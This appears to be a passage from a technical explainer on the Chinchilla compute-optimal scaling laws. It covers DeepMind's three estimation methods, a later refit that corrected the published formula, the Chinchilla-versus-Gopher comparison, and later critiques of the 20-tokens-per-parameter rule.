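In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Gopher, reported that DeepMind would have got a better model by using Gopher's compute to train a smaller one on more text. They trained over 400 models, ranging from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to estimate how best to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. They then tested this estimate by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

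### Three estimates of the best size

One estimate came from training curves. The team trained models with up to 10 billion parameters for four different lengths each and recorded the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the model with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law through these models. The best model size and number of tokens both grew as compute to the power 0.50, so 100 times the compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

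For the fixed-compute estimate, the team chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At each budget they trained models of different sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too little capacity and the largest were trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to estimate the size with the lowest loss.

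The last estimate came from fitting one formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the loss from having only N parameters, and the last is the loss from training on only D tokens.

| Method | Power of compute at which the best size grows | Best size for Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|
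| Training curves | 0.50 | 67 billion |
| Fixed compute | 0.49 | About 61 billion (calculated from the published table) |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 40 billion |

Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73. All three of DeepMind's estimates implied that Gopher was at least four times too large for its compute budget. They extrapolate a long way, though, because that budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets DeepMind tested.

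According to the training curves, a model of Gopher's size would be the best use of compute only at 17.2 times Gopher's budget, with 5.9 trillion training tokens. (The text of the paper gives 6.8 trillion, closer to the fixed-compute estimate of 7.1 trillion.) MassiveText contained only 2.35 trillion tokens, so DeepMind would have had to repeat text or collect more. For Gopher's actual budget, the estimated best size was 67 billion parameters, trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, which MassiveText could largely supply.

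### What the fitted formula implies for Gopher

With the published values, the formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

For Gopher, N^0.34 is about 7,800, so limited size adds 406.4/7,800, or 0.05, to the predicted loss. D^0.28 is about 1,640, so limited data adds 0.25, five times as much. The predicted loss is 1.99. For Chinchilla, limited size adds 0.08 and limited data adds 0.16, and the predicted loss is 1.94.

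This fit turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of DeepMind's runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart. Refitting the formula to 240 of them gave

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes for the difference. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. More importantly, DeepMind's fitting software stopped before it reached the best values, because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this. The same fault explains why DeepMind reported an implausibly narrow range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. Besiroglu's team estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training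 runs.

| Fit and model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, Gopher | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Published, Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Refitted, Gopher | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Refitted, Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

By these calculations, the correction roughly halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage, from 0.057 to 0.026. It also brings the three methods into agreement. DeepMind's own fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the refit implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. For the budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs that Hoffmann and colleagues assigned to Gopher, the refitted formula gives an optimum of 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's.

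The refit also gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute Gopher used because of its imbalance. A model with 47 billion parameters, trained on 885 billion tokens, would have the same predicted loss as Gopher but take 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, about half of Gopher's 5.04 × 10²³.

All such corrections rely on data read from DeepMind's charts, because the company never released the raw results, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) separately read 115 points and got an interval about 0.045 wide for the same exponent, more than 40 times as wide as DeepMind's. This confirms that the uncertainty was much larger than DeepMind reported, but it adds no new training runs.

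### The direct test

DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. It has 80 layers, like Gopher, but is half as wide, so each matrix is a quarter of the size.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (average of 62 tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual recall, 64 examples given) | 28.2% | 35.5% |
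| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. It also did worse on only four BIG-bench tasks. It predicted text better on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public text collection, though Hoffmann and colleagues warn that its larger training set may have contained more of the test material. They put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench because they consider this less of a risk there.

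### How fair the comparison was

Hoffmann and colleagues describe the two budgets as equal. But by the 6ND rule, training Chinchilla took 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 17% more than Gopher, and the difference is 20% by the layer-by-layer count used earlier. The budgets look equal only if Gopher's is taken as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, a figure that is unexplained.

Chinchilla's extra compute explains little of its predicted lead over Gopher. Stopping Chinchilla at 1.2 trillion tokens would have made the two models' 6ND totals equal and, according to the refitted formula, raised its loss by about 0.004, a sixth of that lead.

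Chinchilla also had several improvements unrelated to its size. DeepMind replaced Adam with AdamW, a version that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, separately from the gradient update. The new tokenizer skipped a step that standardises characters, which helped with mathematics and chemistry, although 94% of its vocabulary was unchanged. The data mix had slightly more books and less web text, and the longer run went through the main web collection 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times.

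The most important of these changes may have been keeping a 32-bit copy of the parameters, which Gopher lacked. Gopher stored its parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Gopher's learning rate, which roughly sets how far Adam moves a parameter in one step, peaked at 0.00004 and then fell tenfold. Ordinary rounding would therefore discard a typical change to a parameter near 0.02.

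DeepMind had tried to avoid this with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. An update a third the size of the gap between the two values then moves the parameter by the whole gap about a third of the time. This is correct on average but adds noise, and many of Gopher's parameters still went many steps without changing.

In the 417-million-parameter tests described earlier, Rae and colleagues found that stochastic rounding did better than ordinary rounding but worse than keeping the 32-bit copy. Hoffmann and colleagues then compared the full Gopher and Chinchilla optimiser setups on a 680-million-parameter model, and Chinchilla's was clearly better. AdamW alone also beat Adam at 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, though only after about 80% of the training. Neither team measured the effect of these changes at 70 or 280 billion parameters.

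The Pile results suggest that the optimiser and the 32-bit copy could have contributed to Chinchilla's advantage. Chinchilla's prediction error was at least 2.7% lower than Gopher's on every part of the collection, and 3.5% lower on ordinary web pages, while the refitted formula predicts a difference of only 1.3%. The comparison is rough because the formula was fitted to different text, and leaked test text or errors in the formula could explain some of the excess.

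The direct test cannot show how much of Chinchilla's lead came from its size and training length, because DeepMind compared only two large models, trained each once, and tested nothing in between.

The smaller runs are better evidence on this point, since they deliberately varied model size and training length and used one data mix. At 10²¹ FLOPs, DeepMind trained a model of the size it recommended, 2.80 billion parameters, and one of the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended, 4.74 billion. Both used the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. In fixed-compute tests on two other datasets, the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code, close to the main result. Together with Chinchilla's success, these results make it very likely that Gopher was too large for its compute budget,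 though how much this hurt its performance is uncertain.

### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Training usually starts with large adjustments and makes them smaller towards the end, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule, of about 130 billion tokens, for every model, and treated losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than they would have been in runs planned to end there. This would make small budgets appear to need more tokens than they do, and the best number of tokens appear to grow more slowly with budget than it does.

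A model performs better when its learning rate schedule matches the length of its training run. DeepMind found that performance clearly dropped when the schedule was more than 25% too long. But in later experiments, this mismatch explained little of the disagreement over model size.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed more than 900 training runs with models of up to 901 million parameters. They began with a setup close to Kaplan and colleagues' and corrected it in stages:

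| Setup | Power of compute at which the best size grows |
|---|---|
| Similar to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 |
| Also counting the output layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

The output layer, which turns vectors into token probabilities, takes a small share of the compute in a large model but most of it in a tiny one. The warm-up, when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the best training run for many of the smaller budgets. The fixed batch size was also too large for small models, which were updated only a few hundred times. Correcting these problems reproduced DeepMind's result, even without learning-rate decay.

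In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attributed more of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Their count left out the embeddings, the table of token vectors, which make up much of a small model. When Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate models of the sizes in the earlier study and left out the embeddings, they got powers between 0.74 and 0.78. In their own experiment with five models, the power was 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without. Those models had at most 4.6 million parameters, so Porian and colleagues' larger experiment is the better guide to how much each factor mattered. Both teams agree that the earlier advice came from measurements on small models and that the decay schedule contributed little to it.

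### How well the 20-token rule has held up

The parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper don't all match its published model dimensions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard formula applied to those dimensions gives a different count for all 50 models, by up to 15.2%. A formula with five attention matrices per layer instead of four matched the reported counts for 44 models. The fifth is probably the matrix for relative positions, which Gopher also had. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter with any of the counts. An error that affected small and large models differently could have made the ratio rise or fall with compute, but the discrepancies were too small to do this.

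Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the fixed-compute method can also give the wrong answer, even on simulated data without noise, because the loss curves are not true parabolas. The errors grow when the tested model sizes are not centred on the best one. Applied to the reconstructed DeepMind data, the method chose a split between model size and training data that would waste 37.9% of Chinchilla's compute budget, or 12.5% after the team removed unreliable points. They calculated this waste from the fitted formula, so it reflects a disagreement between two methods rather than waste observed in training. DeepMind's published estimate from the fixed-compute method, about 61 billion parameters, would waste only around 1% by the refitted formula.

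A more serious criticism concerns the formula. It adds separate terms for size and data, so the benefit of more text is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is wrong: increasing both together lowers the loss more than the separate terms predict. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power,

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

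which is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. For three runs of about 10²² FLOPs, beyond the range used for fitting, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On another set of large runs, the two formulas did about equally well, with errors of 2.5% and 2.3%.

The original formula's errors reached several percent where model size and data were most unbalanced. Gopher was very unbalanced, with about one token per parameter, so the formula cannot reliably measure a 1.3% difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is also not safe at every scale. Videau and colleagues report that the best ratios implied by the two formulas differ 100-fold at the largest current compute budgets, and that their own formula follows the measured trend more closely.

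Other recent work supports this conclusion. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the Chinchilla formula fits poorly and has no theoretical basis, and proposes fitting the losses with a neural network instead. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) adds batch size to the formula and gets a quite different optimal model size, which it takes as a reason not to use the new formula to choose model size. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text.

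Gopher was too large for its compute budget even if the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is well below 20. At a ratio of 5, the best size would be about 130 billion parameters, less than half of Gopher's 280 billion.

### Why developers train small models for longer

A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for its training compute, but running the model also takes compute, about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token it processes or generates. Chinchilla therefore needs a quarter as much compute per token as Gopher, and its parameters take a quarter of the memory. When many people will use a model, it can be worth using more training compute to make it smaller than the compute-optimal size.

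Under the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, instead of 1.4 trillion, to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but processing each token after training would take half as much. The smaller model would therefore use less compute in total once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens after training.

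Shrinking the model further quickly increases the compute needed to match Chinchilla. A model with 17.5 billion parameters would need about 29 trillion tokens and five times Chinchilla's training compute. These figures are rough estimates because the formula is less accurate for such long training.

Czech and colleagues describe how developers across the industry deliberately train small and medium-sized models past the compute-optimal point but often keep their largest models close to it. Meta's Llama 3 models fit this pattern. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter, nearly 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. The 405-billion-parameter model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which works out to about 39 tokens per parameter by the 6ND rule.
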